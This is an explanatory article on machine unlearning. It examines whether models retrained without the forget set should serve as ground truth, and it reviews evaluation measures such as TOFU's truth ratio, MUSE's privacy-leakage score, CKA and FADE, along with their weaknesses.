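# Models never trained on the target data as ground truth for capability removal

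## What is a counterfactual reference model, and why judge removal by it?

Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular training data from a model after training. A developer may want this because a patient has withdrawn consent for the use of her records, because an attacker has slipped false examples into the data, or because the model could help someone build a weapon. A counterfactual reference model is the model the developer would have obtained by training without that data. Much of the field treats it as the correct result, and judges a removal method by how closely the model it produces resembles the reference model.

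An average is the simplest example. Suppose the "model" is the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, which is 10, and the person who supplied the 30 asks for it to be removed. We can recompute the mean from the other four numbers, which gives 5. If we kept the total (50) and the count (5), it is quicker to subtract 30 from the total and 1 from the count, then divide 20 by 4. This also gives 5, so the result doesn't show which method was used.

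Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, coined the field's name and generalised this trick. They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depends on the data only through a few stored sums. Deleting an example then means subtracting its share from each sum. In a detector for malicious JavaScript, deletion took less than a second, while retraining took over a day.

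Large neural networks keep no such sums. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025) explains that each training update depends on all the updates before it, so one example's contribution carries over into everything that follows and can't simply be subtracted. Anyone who edits the network to remove the data can only approximate the result of retraining, and needs a standard for how good the approximation is.

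### Definitions

The training data D consists of the forget set F, whose influence someone wants to remove, and the retain set D\F, which is the rest. Training on D gives the original model, and applying a removal method to it gives the unlearned model. Training from scratch on D\F gives the reference model, which papers also call the oracle, the retrained model or the retain-only model.

Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order. A training seed fixes these choices, and a different seed gives a somewhat different network from the same data. So the reference is a distribution of models, called the retraining distribution, rather than a single model.

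Suppose the program instead picks two numbers from the list at random and averages only those. Without the 30 there are six possible pairs, and retraining returns 3, 4, 6 or 7 with probability 1/6 each and 5 with probability 1/3. An exact removal method must reproduce these probabilities, but it doesn't have to retrain every time. It can look up which pair the original run picked, keep the result if the pair didn't include the 30, and draw again from the remaining four numbers if it did. Four of the ten original pairs contain the 30, so the method keeps the original result six times out of ten, and its output probabilities still match those of retraining exactly.

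Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, give the general form. Let Θ′ be the unlearned model and Θ_R a reference model, both random, and let 𝓛 stand for "the distribution of". Exact unlearning requires, for every dataset and every forget set, that

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R).$$

Approximate unlearning requires only that a chosen distance between the two distributions stay within a tolerance τ:

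$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \le \tau.$$

The distance may compare the models' weights, or their behaviour on some set of prompts. One popular version, the (ε, δ) guarantee, comes from differential privacy. For the two-number program, the distance could be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of results. A method that returns 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 equally often then has a distance of 2/15, about 0.13, from retraining, and passes if τ is 0.2. A method that always returns 5 has a distance of 2/3 and fails, even though 5 is the most likely result of retraining.

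Yoon and colleagues think many distance measures are reasonable as long as the baseline is a model retrained on D\F. But a model can be close to that reference on one measure and far from it on another.

### From search results to language models

The standard comes from privacy law. Cao and Yang cite among their motives a ruling by the EU's highest court on the "right to be forgotten", under which Google had removed 171,183 links from its results by October 2014. They proposed measuring "completeness", the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one give the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. Three of their four systems scored 100%, and the fourth, a spam filter, scored 99.4%.

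They also saw that random training complicates this, so they accepted agreement with any one of the systems that retraining could have produced. This criterion is weaker than it looks, because a method can meet it and still leak information about the deleted data. In the two-number program, a method could return 7 whenever the deleted number was large and 3 whenever it was small. Retraining could have produced either result, but the method's choice reveals whether the deleted number was large or small.

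In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) closed this gap by requiring equality in distribution: deleting one person's data must yield a model with the same distribution as training on everyone else's. One of them had learned by email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, that some participants had withdrawn. They note that a bound on the distance between the distributions would give an approximate version of the definition, and that retraining always meets the exact version, so the only difficulty is computation. The target is therefore always well defined, and the research problem is to reach it with less computation. They studied k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into groups around central points. One of their two methods rounds the central points to a grid and, when a deletion request comes in, checks whether any rounded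 point would have moved. Much like the pair check above, it retrains only if one would have, or if the deleted record was one of the random starting points. Across six datasets, the two methods reduced the computation needed for deletion by a factor of more than 100 on average.

The law is less definite than the mathematics. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, has applied since 2018 and entitles people to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds. In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, the French data protection authority, CNIL, extends this right to AI models that are not anonymous, but in *AI and GDPR* it accepts that cost or technical impossibility may justify a refusal. In *Models in the dark*, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) report that retraining is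 widely seen as the most compliant route, and that opinions conflict on whether a person can demand it.

Shrishak, writing for the European Data Protection Board, likewise names retraining as the method that implements erasure effectively, but doubts whether the aim should be a model indistinguishable from a retrained one, because retraining can itself produce different models. That seems to be a reason to compare distributions of models instead of single models, but not obviously a reason to give up the comparison.

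Work on language models kept this definition almost unchanged. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes matching a retrained model as a prevailing goal for language models, and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (September 2026) still defines approximate unlearning as closeness to a retrained model that is too expensive to train. Benchmarks vary in whether they include a retrained model. Of those that Yoon and colleagues examine, TOFU and MUSE do, while RWKU and WMDP do not. RWKU tests for real-world knowledge, and WMDP scores a model's answers to questions about biological, chemical and cyber security hazards.

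### The argument for the standard

The case for judging removal this way is that the influence of data on a model is the difference between the model as it is and the model as it would have been without the data. Retraining without the data shows what that second model would have been like. So if the unlearned model is indistinguishable from a retrained one, no influence remains and the removal has succeeded.

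The idea of influence as a difference is not peculiar to unlearning. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace it to work on memorization, where Vitaly Feldman defined a score in 2020 for how far a model has memorized an example x with label y:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D)}[f(x)=y] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}[f(x)=y].$$

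The left-hand probability is the chance that a model trained on all the data gives x its label, and the right-hand one is the same chance for a model trained without x. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "chair", a model trained on it may well answer "chair", while a model trained without it will almost certainly answer "cat", so the score is high. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat, the score is near zero because the model can learn the label from the other cats in the data. A related score measures how much training on one example changes the prediction on another.

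Removing an example's influence therefore need not make the model fail on it. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes whose forget set holds two circles and a star. The retain set has many other circles but few other stars, so the reference model still gets the forgotten circles right but gets the star wrong. A perfectly unlearned model does the same. Unlearning has to remove only the knowledge that training on the forget set added, and the two circles added hardly any.

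This approach assumes that there is a definite set of training data to leave out. One patient's records are easy to identify, but the data behind a general skill may not be. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that an ability such as detecting edges in images may arise from so many different examples that no natural subset accounts for it. The whole approach therefore faces a serious question about which data to leave out when training a reference model for a hazardous capability.

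Retraining shows what would have happened only if a model's behaviour depends on which data it saw and not on the order, as Yu and colleagues point out. Developers now train language models in stages, so Yu and colleagues tested whether order affects removal. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets, varying the position of the forget set (the dataset to be removed later) from first to last. They then ran the same removal procedure on each model. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by over 20% depending on the order, and forgetting was usually slowest when the model had learned the forget set last. For a simplified linear model, they proved that two models trained in different orders diverge exponentially during removal by gradient ascent (training in reverse on the forget set), so eventually they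 cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

The proof and experiments cover only methods that use the forget set alone, not methods that also use the retain set. The result seems to me a bigger problem for methods of that kind than for the standard itself. A developer who knows the original sequence of training stages can repeat it without F, which again gives a definite answer to what would have happened. Without that knowledge, there are several candidate reference models and no obvious way to choose among them. Even when the sequence is fixed, retraining is informative only if reference models from different seeds are reasonably alike, and only if somebody can afford to train one or can find an adequate substitute.

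The last step, from "nothing distinguishes them" to "the removal has succeeded", is the hardest to justify in practice. Researchers can't compare two models in every respect, so they pick some measurements, and a match rules out only the differences those measurements can detect. The conclusion therefore depends largely on how they measure the distance between the models.

A retrained model may also not behave as anyone wants. Yoon and colleagues consider two such cases: a model that lacks the deleted evidence may invent an answer, and a model that never saw F may still answer correctly because the same facts appear elsewhere in D\F. They reply that neither is a failure of removal, and that wanting the model to stay silent regardless is a different goal. This is surely right for a deletion request. But when the concern is a dangerous capability, the reference model may still have it, and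 an unlearned model that also has it will match the reference. So even if a match shows that the influence of F is gone, it doesn't show that the capability is gone.

### Removal and suppression

Suppression means making a model less likely to show some knowledge or capability, whether or not it is still stored in the weights. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that removal and suppression are different goals and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. A filter on a chatbot's output can block a phone number without changing the model. A developer can also delete every record of that number and retrain, and the new model may still produce it because it learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. This is why the paper puts "gold standard" in quotation marks when referring to retraining.

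Tests that count wrong answers as forgetting can't distinguish removal from refusal. Suppose a reference model answers 20 out of 100 questions about the forget set correctly, from what it learned elsewhere. A model that refuses all 100 scores better on such a test than a model that gets 20 right, even though the second is closer to the reference. Yoon and colleagues, who would reserve the word "unlearning" for removal, describe a case where refusal hides a larger failure. A developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning data without permission, and must later remove the data's influence. The model can learn to refuse every problem in that dataset while keeping the general mathematical skill it gained from it. They call such a skill a derived capability. Under the retraining standard, the developer must remove it to the extent that the reference model lacks it.

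Membership inference is one of two kinds of test that don't rely on whether a model refuses. It uses the model's behaviour, such as unusually high confidence on a passage, to guess whether a given example was in its training data. After a successful removal, the guesses about the forget set should match those for a reference model.

A relearning test trains the unlearned model on target data and measures how fast the missing knowledge or capability returns. If it returns much faster than a reference model acquires it from the same data, unlearning probably left traces of the original training in the weights.

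## How is distance from the reference model measured?

Researchers have compared unlearned models with reference models by their accuracy, weights, internal representations and answers. An unlearned model can be within a point or two of the reference on one of these measures but further from it on another than the original model was before unlearning.

### Accuracy

The cheapest comparison is between test scores. Let A(θ, S) be the share of examples in a set S that a model with weights θ gets right, and write θ_u for the unlearned model and θ_r for the reference model. The accuracy gap is

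$$G(\theta_u, S) = |A(\theta_u, S) - A(\theta_r, S)|.$$

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, applied nine removal methods to an image classifier trained on ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes). The forget set was every training image from 100 classes. They measured the gap G from the retrained model on the forget set, on the retain set, and on fresh test images from the forgotten classes and from the retained classes. They then multiplied the four values of 1 − G into one score, where 1 is a perfect match. DUCK, which pushes the features of each forgotten image towards the nearest wrong class, scored 0.96 and stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the retrained model on all four sets. Gradient ascent scored 0.12, mainly because its accuracy on the retained classes fell from 80% to 11%.

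The accuracy gap reveals a wrecked model, but two models can have the same accuracy and still give different answers on individual inputs. For example, two classifiers that each get 60 of 100 images right may have no mistakes in common, in which case exactly one of them is right on 80 of the images. Cao and Yang's "completeness" avoids this problem because it compares the two models input by input.

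Models that make the same predictions can still differ in confidence. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, tested for this one image at a time. They trained 90 extra models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For each target image, some of these models had learned and then unlearned it, and others had never seen it. Each group gives a distribution of confidence in the image's correct label. Given a new confidence value, the tester picks the group whose distribution makes that value more likely. If unlearning were the same as retraining without the image, the tester would pick the right group half the time.

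One of the tested methods, ℓ1-sparse, deletes the smallest weights and then fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on the retain set. Its accuracy on the forget set was 57.5%, close to the 59.5% from retraining, but in the hardest setting the per-example test still distinguished the two models 81.1% of the time. The averages also hid damage to some of the retained data. The method scored 94.8% on the whole retain set, compared with 99.8% for retraining, but only 45.1%, compared with 96.2%, on the retained images that models tend to memorize individually.

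When the forget set is small, the original model has almost the same accuracy as the reference, so it passes the test before any removal. Some researchers therefore divide the unlearned model's gap from the reference by the original model's gap and subtract the result from 1. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, point out that this makes the score unstable. If the original model scores 71% and the reference 70%, an unlearned model at 70.4% gets 0.6 and one at 71.4% gets −0.4, even though a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance.

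### Weights

Comparing the weights looks more thorough, since two models with identical weights agree about everything. The usual measure treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and takes the relative distance between the lists:

$$\frac{\lVert \theta_u - \theta_r \rVert}{\lVert \theta_r \rVert}.$$

Distance between weights can mislead because many different lists of weights describe the same function. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units. The first unit multiplies x by 1 and the second multiplies it by 3, and each outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is 2 times the first unit's output plus 5 times the second's, so x = 1 gives 17. Swapping the two units, along with the weights attached to them, leaves the function unchanged but turns the list of weights from (1, 3, 2, 5) into (3, 1, 5, 2), a relative distance of 0.82. If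 we instead keep the original order and lower the last weight from 5 to 4, x = 1 gives 14, but the relative distance is only 0.16, about a fifth of the distance produced by the swap.

A layer of n hidden units has n! equivalent orderings, and two training runs are unlikely to put the same feature in the same place. Matching the units before measuring distance would help, but Mahdavi and colleagues note that training can also produce models with quite different weights that behave alike. The comparison is also biased, because an unlearned model starts from the original model's weights and usually stays near them, while a reference model with another seed starts somewhere else. Much of the distance between them may therefore come from the seed rather than the forget set. Mahdavi and colleagues recommend comparing the models' outputs, as most work on language models does.

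### TOFU and the truth ratio

Accuracy is hard to define for a language model because a correct answer can take many forms. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark around this problem. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned existing language models on this data. Since the authors don't exist, the models can't have learned about them elsewhere. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data), and the reference is the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the others. Retraining therefore means repeating only the fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining.

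For each question q, GPT-4 also wrote a paraphrase ã of the correct answer and a set 𝒜 of five answers that have the same form but are false. If the correct answer is that an author writes historical fiction, a false one may say romance. The truth ratio compares the probabilities that a model gives to them:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

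The exponents correct for the length of each answer. If a model assigns a length-adjusted probability of 0.4 to the paraphrase and an average of 0.1 to the false answers, the ratio is 0.25, so the model evidently contains some information about the correct answer. A ratio near 1 means the paraphrase and the false answers are about equally probable. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact wording in the training data. Maini and colleagues chose not to compare raw probabilities because two reference models trained with different seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer, even though neither has seen the forget set.

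Every question in the forget set now has one ratio from the unlearned model and one from the reference. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two collections of ratios. For each value r, it computes the share of ratios in each collection that are at or below r. Its statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares at any r. Unlike a comparison of averages, the test also detects differences in spread. It converts D into a p-value, which is the probability of a D at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. The benchmark calls this p-value "forget quality". A value above 0.05 means the test finds no significant difference between the two models' ratios.

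The measure can distinguish a model trained on the target data from one that wasn't. When Maini and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on all the data with one fine-tuned on 90% of it, the p-value on the missing 10% was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of the four removal methods they tried reached a p-value of 0.05 on the smallest forget set. On larger sets, some methods scored well but left the models unusable. Models often began to produce gibberish after only two passes over the forget set.

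A p-value isn't a distance, however, because it also depends on how many questions there are. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

$$p \approx 2\exp(-nD^2)$$

for a forget set of n questions. Suppose D is 0.2. With the 40 questions of the smallest forget set, p is about 0.4 and the model passes comfortably. With the 400 questions of the largest, p is about 0.0000002. The models are equally far apart in both cases, so scores are comparable only between forget sets of the same size, and a high score on a small one may just mean that there wasn't enough data to detect a difference.

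The score also depends on which wording of the answers is tested. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all of TOFU, then used gradient ascent to remove the smallest forget set. They report forget quality as the logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is ideal. It rose from −20.73 before removal to −5.03 after, even though the model still recited the forgotten answers word for word. For example, it still said that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrased answers with the original wording, the score fell to −31.05, lower than before removal.

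A score of −5.03 is still a clear fail, since a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to −1.3. But the score improved a great deal without any forgetting, so it would have misled a researcher who used it to choose between methods. The absolute numbers also need care, because two sets of 40 ratios that don't overlap at all give a base-10 logarithm of about −23. The score of −31.05 must therefore come from more than one value per question or from a different logarithm.

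Yoon and colleagues cite later papers that use TOFU's questions without comparing the unlearned model with the reference model. These papers count a failure to reproduce the answers as success.

### MUSE and membership inference

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on real text, using BBC news articles in one experiment and the Harry Potter books in another. They then tried to remove part of that text with eight methods. One of their criteria uses Min-K% Prob, a membership inference test based on the least probable words in a passage. A model assigns very low probabilities to fewer words in a passage it trained on than in a new one.

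To turn this into a score, the benchmark sets the forget set against held-out passages of the same kind that no model has trained on. Let AUC be the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen held-out one. It is close to 0 for the original model, which has seen the forget set many times, and should be close to 0.5 for a model that has seen neither. The privacy-leakage score is the relative difference from the reference:

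$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}(\theta_u) - \mathrm{AUC}(\theta_r)}{\mathrm{AUC}(\theta_r)}.$$

The formula uses the reference model's AUC instead of 0.5 because the two sets of passages may differ for reasons unrelated to training. If the forget-set articles use rarer words, they will score as less familiar even on a model never trained on them, and the same should be true of a perfectly unlearned model. On the news articles the reference model's AUC was 0.47, so the score can run from −100% to about +113%. A strongly negative score means the forget set still scores as familiar. A strongly positive one means it scores as less familiar than text the model was never trained on, which reveals just as clearly that the model was once trained on it.

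Lee and colleagues accept scores within 5 percentage points of zero. These are some of their results on the news articles. The two memorization columns measure how much the model's output overlaps with the forgotten text and with answers to questions about it, and the last column measures answers about the retain set.

| Model | Forgotten text | Forgotten facts | PrivLeak (%) | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
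| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

The reference model scores well above zero on forgotten text and facts, because some continuations are easy to guess and some facts appear elsewhere. MUSE still treats lower scores as better in those two columns, as Yoon and colleagues point out, so only the privacy score measures distance from the reference. Matching the reference in one column isn't enough, as the last two methods show. The Who's Harry Potter method, which steers the model's word probabilities away from those of a copy trained further on the forget set, nearly matches the reference on forgotten text. Gradient ascent with extra training nearly matches it on forgotten facts.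 But in both cases an outsider could pick out the forget set almost every time.

Gradient ascent, used alone, destroys the model but almost passes the privacy test, with a score of 5.2%. A model that can no longer produce sensible text performs equally badly on forgotten and held-out passages, so the test shows little difference between them.

The score also has the weaknesses of Min-K% Prob, which can depend on how the data are split and vary widely between random samples, according to *EvoMU* (2026). And because the score is an average over passages, it can hide a few that the model has memorized especially well. Naderloui and colleagues found this problem with images when they tried to distinguish those unlearned with a method called Scrub from those never in the training data. Their test was right 51.8% of the time on randomly chosen images, hardly better than guessing, but 68.3% of the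 time on easily memorized images that were unlearned together with ordinary ones. Someone with an unusual medical record may therefore have much less protection than the average suggests.

### Internal representations

All of these output tests can give a good score to a model that has changed only in its final layer. A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer turns the features into a label. Someone with access to the weights can ignore the final layer and use the features for another purpose.

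Comparing features number by number would run into the same ordering problem as comparing weights. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids it by comparing relationships between images. Feed the same n images to both models. For the first model, make an n-by-n table K whose entry for images i and j is the dot product of their features, which is large when the model represents them alike. Make a table L in the same way for the second model. Then centre both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, and call the results K̃ and L̃. With HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, defined up to a constant that cancels as

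$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij},$$

the alignment is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

The similarity score runs from 0 to 1. It is high if both models place two dog breeds close together and a lorry far from either, whichever hidden units carry the information. Swapping hidden units doesn't change the score, because a dot product doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

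DUCK does much less well on this measure than its near-perfect accuracy suggests. When Kim and colleagues compared features on three other image collections, DUCK's average alignment with the retrained model was 0.86, but the original model's was already 0.85. All nine methods produced features closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. Changing only the last layer gave features and accuracy scores much like those from changing every layer, so Kim and colleagues suspect that the methods take the shortcut of leaving most of the network unchanged. Gradient ascent has the opposite problem, producing features that resemble neither model's.

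A model can unlearn exactly and still be closer to the original than to one retrained model, though. The two-number program from the previous section does this whenever it keeps its original answer, which it usually does. It would be fairer to compare DUCK's score with the alignment between two models retrained with different seeds. If that were also about 0.86, DUCK would be as close to a retrained model as another retrained model is. Kim and colleagues use only one retrained model and assign it an alignment of 1, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

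They also make the test harder by forgetting the classes that most resemble the test images. When they choose the forgotten classes at random, similar classes remain in the retain set, and the retrained model learns much the same features from them. In the harder test, the original and retrained models differ more, so a method has to change the original model more to succeed. As they raised the number of such classes from 100 to 300, DUCK's accuracy score stayed high while its representation score fell.

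CKA can't show whether a model has forgotten a single photograph, because removing one example barely changes the overall pattern of similarities. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and add that accuracy has the same limitation.

### Whole output distributions

The truth ratio looks at six answers to each question, but a model gives some probability to every possible answer. A classifier has a short list of labels, so we can compare the full distributions directly. Mahdavi and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another:

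$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{r}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{u}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

A language model has far too many possible answers to add up, but it can supply samples. FADE, the measure that Cho and colleagues propose, takes 100 answers to each question c from the reference model and works out how much less likely they are under the unlearned model. It then does the reverse, with answers from the unlearned model:

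$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r(\cdot\mid c)}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x \mid c)}{p_u(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u(\cdot\mid c)}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x \mid c)}{p_r(x \mid c)}\right].$$

Both directions are necessary because the first detects answers that the unlearned model has stopped giving, and the second detects answers that it gives but the reference doesn't.

For example, suppose a question about an author's father has one true answer, all plausible wrong guesses count as one alternative, and the model can also refuse.

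| Model | True answer | Other guesses | Refusal | FADE from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5% | 94% | 1% | 0 |
| Reference, another seed | 8% | 91% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Original | 98% | 1% | 1% | 7.0 |
| Model trained to refuse | 1% | 1% | 98% | 8.7 |

The model trained to refuse has almost stopped giving the true answer, but it is further from the reference than the original model is. It now refuses instead, which the reference doesn't do either.

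Cho and colleagues found much the same in practice. They tested five removal methods on all three TOFU forget sets, and trained reference models with three seeds to find the noise floor, meaning the FADE between models that differ only in their seed. No method came near it. NPO, which treats the forgotten answers as bad examples, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal, levelled off far above the floor. Gradient ascent moved the model further from the reference the longer it ran, even when combined with training on the retain set. On the largest forget set, IHL had almost ideal forget quality and kept the model's other abilities, but its FADE was still far from the floor. This is stronger evidence against forget quality than the reciting model, because anyone relying on forget quality here would have concluded that the removal had worked.

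One question is about the profession of an invented author's father. The reference models' answers include videographer, dermatologist and massage therapist. Cho and colleagues report the negative log-likelihood of each answer, where a higher number means a less likely answer. For the ten answers that were likely under one reference model, that model's values ranged from 1.2 to 4.1. The other two reference models gave them values between 0.9 and 10.6, and the DPO model between 13.8 and 24.8. The gradient ascent model, which had collapsed into repeating the word "narratives", gave all ten values above 1,600.

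Reference models trained with different seeds also differ somewhat. One outputs "videographer" about 30% of the time and another about 0.2%. The reference models are much closer to each other than to most of the unlearned models, but on an individual answer, the least typical reference model is not far from the best unlearned one.

The results for image generators are more extreme. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts, on images in 50 artistic styles, and trained reference models without Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. They then used four methods to remove one style at a time. The usual test for this task uses a separate classifier to measure the share of pictures that are no longer in the removed style.

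| Model | Pictures not in the forgotten style | FADE, Monet | FADE, Picasso | FADE, Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| Reference, another seed | 99–100% | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| EDiff | 98–100% | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26–89% | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
| SHS | 77–97% | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 |

For all three styles, all four methods made the model less like the reference than it was before removal. EDiff, which passed the classifier's test almost perfectly, ended up furthest from the reference.

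These numbers are estimates. Exact likelihoods take too much computation for this kind of image model, so Cho and colleagues approximate them from the model's errors in removing noise from pictures, assuming that the approximation error is similar for both models. FADE also has no upper limit, and a few outputs to which one model assigns almost no probability can dominate it, so a score of 340 doesn't mean four times as much remaining knowledge as a score of 85. The reference models all started from the same pretrained Stable Diffusion, which probably helps explain their similarity. Models that differed from the first step of pretraining might be less alike, which would raise the noise floor. Still, the gap between about 1 and more than 140 is too large for these limitations to overturn the main finding.

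### Does the distance matter if only the knowledge has to go?

Refusals and gibberish are so far from the reference because a language model that doesn't know an answer usually guesses. A model that has learned about 180 authors and is asked about another gives the kind of answer that was true of those authors, because it wasn't trained to recognize that this one is missing. For the question about the father's profession, the reference model assigned the DPO model's refusal a negative log-likelihood of 72, which makes it practically impossible. The reference image models also guess. Asked for a Van Gogh, they all produce the same wrong style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. EDiff and ESD produce pictures with no particular style, because these methods train the model to ignore the name.

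For a deletion request, this difference is a failure. Someone who notices that a model loses all sense of style only when the prompt says "Van Gogh" can tell what its developer removed. Cho and colleagues call this a Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. If the forgotten item is a patient's record, the model's refusal reveals that the hospital had that record.

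Matching the reference matters less to someone who only wants the knowledge gone. In the invented example, the model trained to refuse gives the true answer 1% of the time and the reference gives it 5% of the time, so the refusing model is better for this purpose. It may also be better for users, who would usually prefer "I don't know" to a confident story about a dermatologist. FADE counts both differences against the refusing model.

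FADE also counts differences in wording. The DPO model sometimes answered that the father was a civil engineer, starting the sentence with "The father of" instead of the author's name. The reference model gave this answer a negative log-likelihood of 45.8, compared with only 4.1 for "an accountant" in its own usual wording. The profession may explain some of that gap, but most of it probably comes from the phrasing, which has no bearing on what information the model contains.

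A large distance is therefore hard to interpret, since it may reflect knowledge that survived, a new habit of refusing, or a change of style. A small distance is more informative, because when FADE is at the noise floor, the model's ordinary answers to the tested questions reveal little more than the reference model's do. A rare leak could still go undetected. If an unlearned model gives a secret answer once in 1,000 attempts and the reference gives it once in a million, the difference adds less than 0.01 to FADE, and 100 samples would miss the answer about nine times in ten. An attacker who asked 10,000 times would see it about ten times.

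Cho and colleagues hypothesize that fixed reference answers encourage developers to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that methods designed around FADE would make the knowledge harder to recover. This is plausible, but FADE compares only the models' outputs to ordinary prompts, so checking the hypothesis would require something like a relearning test.

### Testing the measures themselves

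Because so many measures disagree, some researchers have begun to test the measures themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) puts 9 removal methods and 16 evaluations into one framework, covers the benchmarks TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and releases more than 450 trained models. It assesses each evaluation on faithfulness, which is how well it separates models that have the knowledge from models that don't, and robustness, which is whether its result stays the same after changes that shouldn't affect it, such as storing the weights at lower precision.

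*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran such a test on 13 measures for a model that handles both images and text. BLEU, which only counts the words and phrases that a model's answer shares with the correct one, ranked first overall. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was the most faithful but less robust than the plain truth ratio. The membership inference measures were less robust to some further training on the forgotten material than to storing the model's weights at lower precision, and a test related to the one MUSE uses ranked last overall.

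BLEU's success is less surprising than it seems, because these tests score a measure on how well it detects knowledge, which is different from how well it measures closeness to a reference model. The tests also leave out the most badly damaged models. When *Open-MMUnlearning* tested robustness, it excluded any model that had lost more than 20% of its general ability. A model that answers everything with gibberish shares no words with the correct answers, so it would look perfectly unlearned on BLEU alone.

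The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's high faithfulness also seems to conflict with the result for the model that improved its forget quality while still reciting the answers. One explanation is that the test works well on models that were either trained normally on the material or never trained on it, and less well on models that a removal method has distorted. Gradient ascent had changed the probabilities of the paraphrased answers, but the model still recited the original ones, a combination that ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

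## How much do reference models differ from one another?

Reference models trained with different seeds are never identical, so even a perfect removal leaves some distance from a reference. A model's distance from a reference matters only if it is clearly larger than the distance between references, which is why Cho and colleagues trained references with three seeds before interpreting FADE.

The two-number program shows how a single reference can mislead. Without the 30, it averages two numbers picked at random from 2, 4, 6 and 8, and two independent runs differ by 1.44 on average. A removal method that returns 7 looks perfect if the only reference run also returned 7, but bad if that run returned 3. Retraining could have produced either number, so we learn little from comparing the method with one run.

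Staying below the noise floor doesn't prove success, though. A method that always returns 5 fails the definition of exact unlearning, yet it is on average only 1 away from a reference run, which is closer than the references are to each other.

The noise floor also differs from the "deletion floor" in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026), which is the error that remains on the deleted records after exact retraining. That error would exist even if every seed produced the same model.

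### The floor for weights

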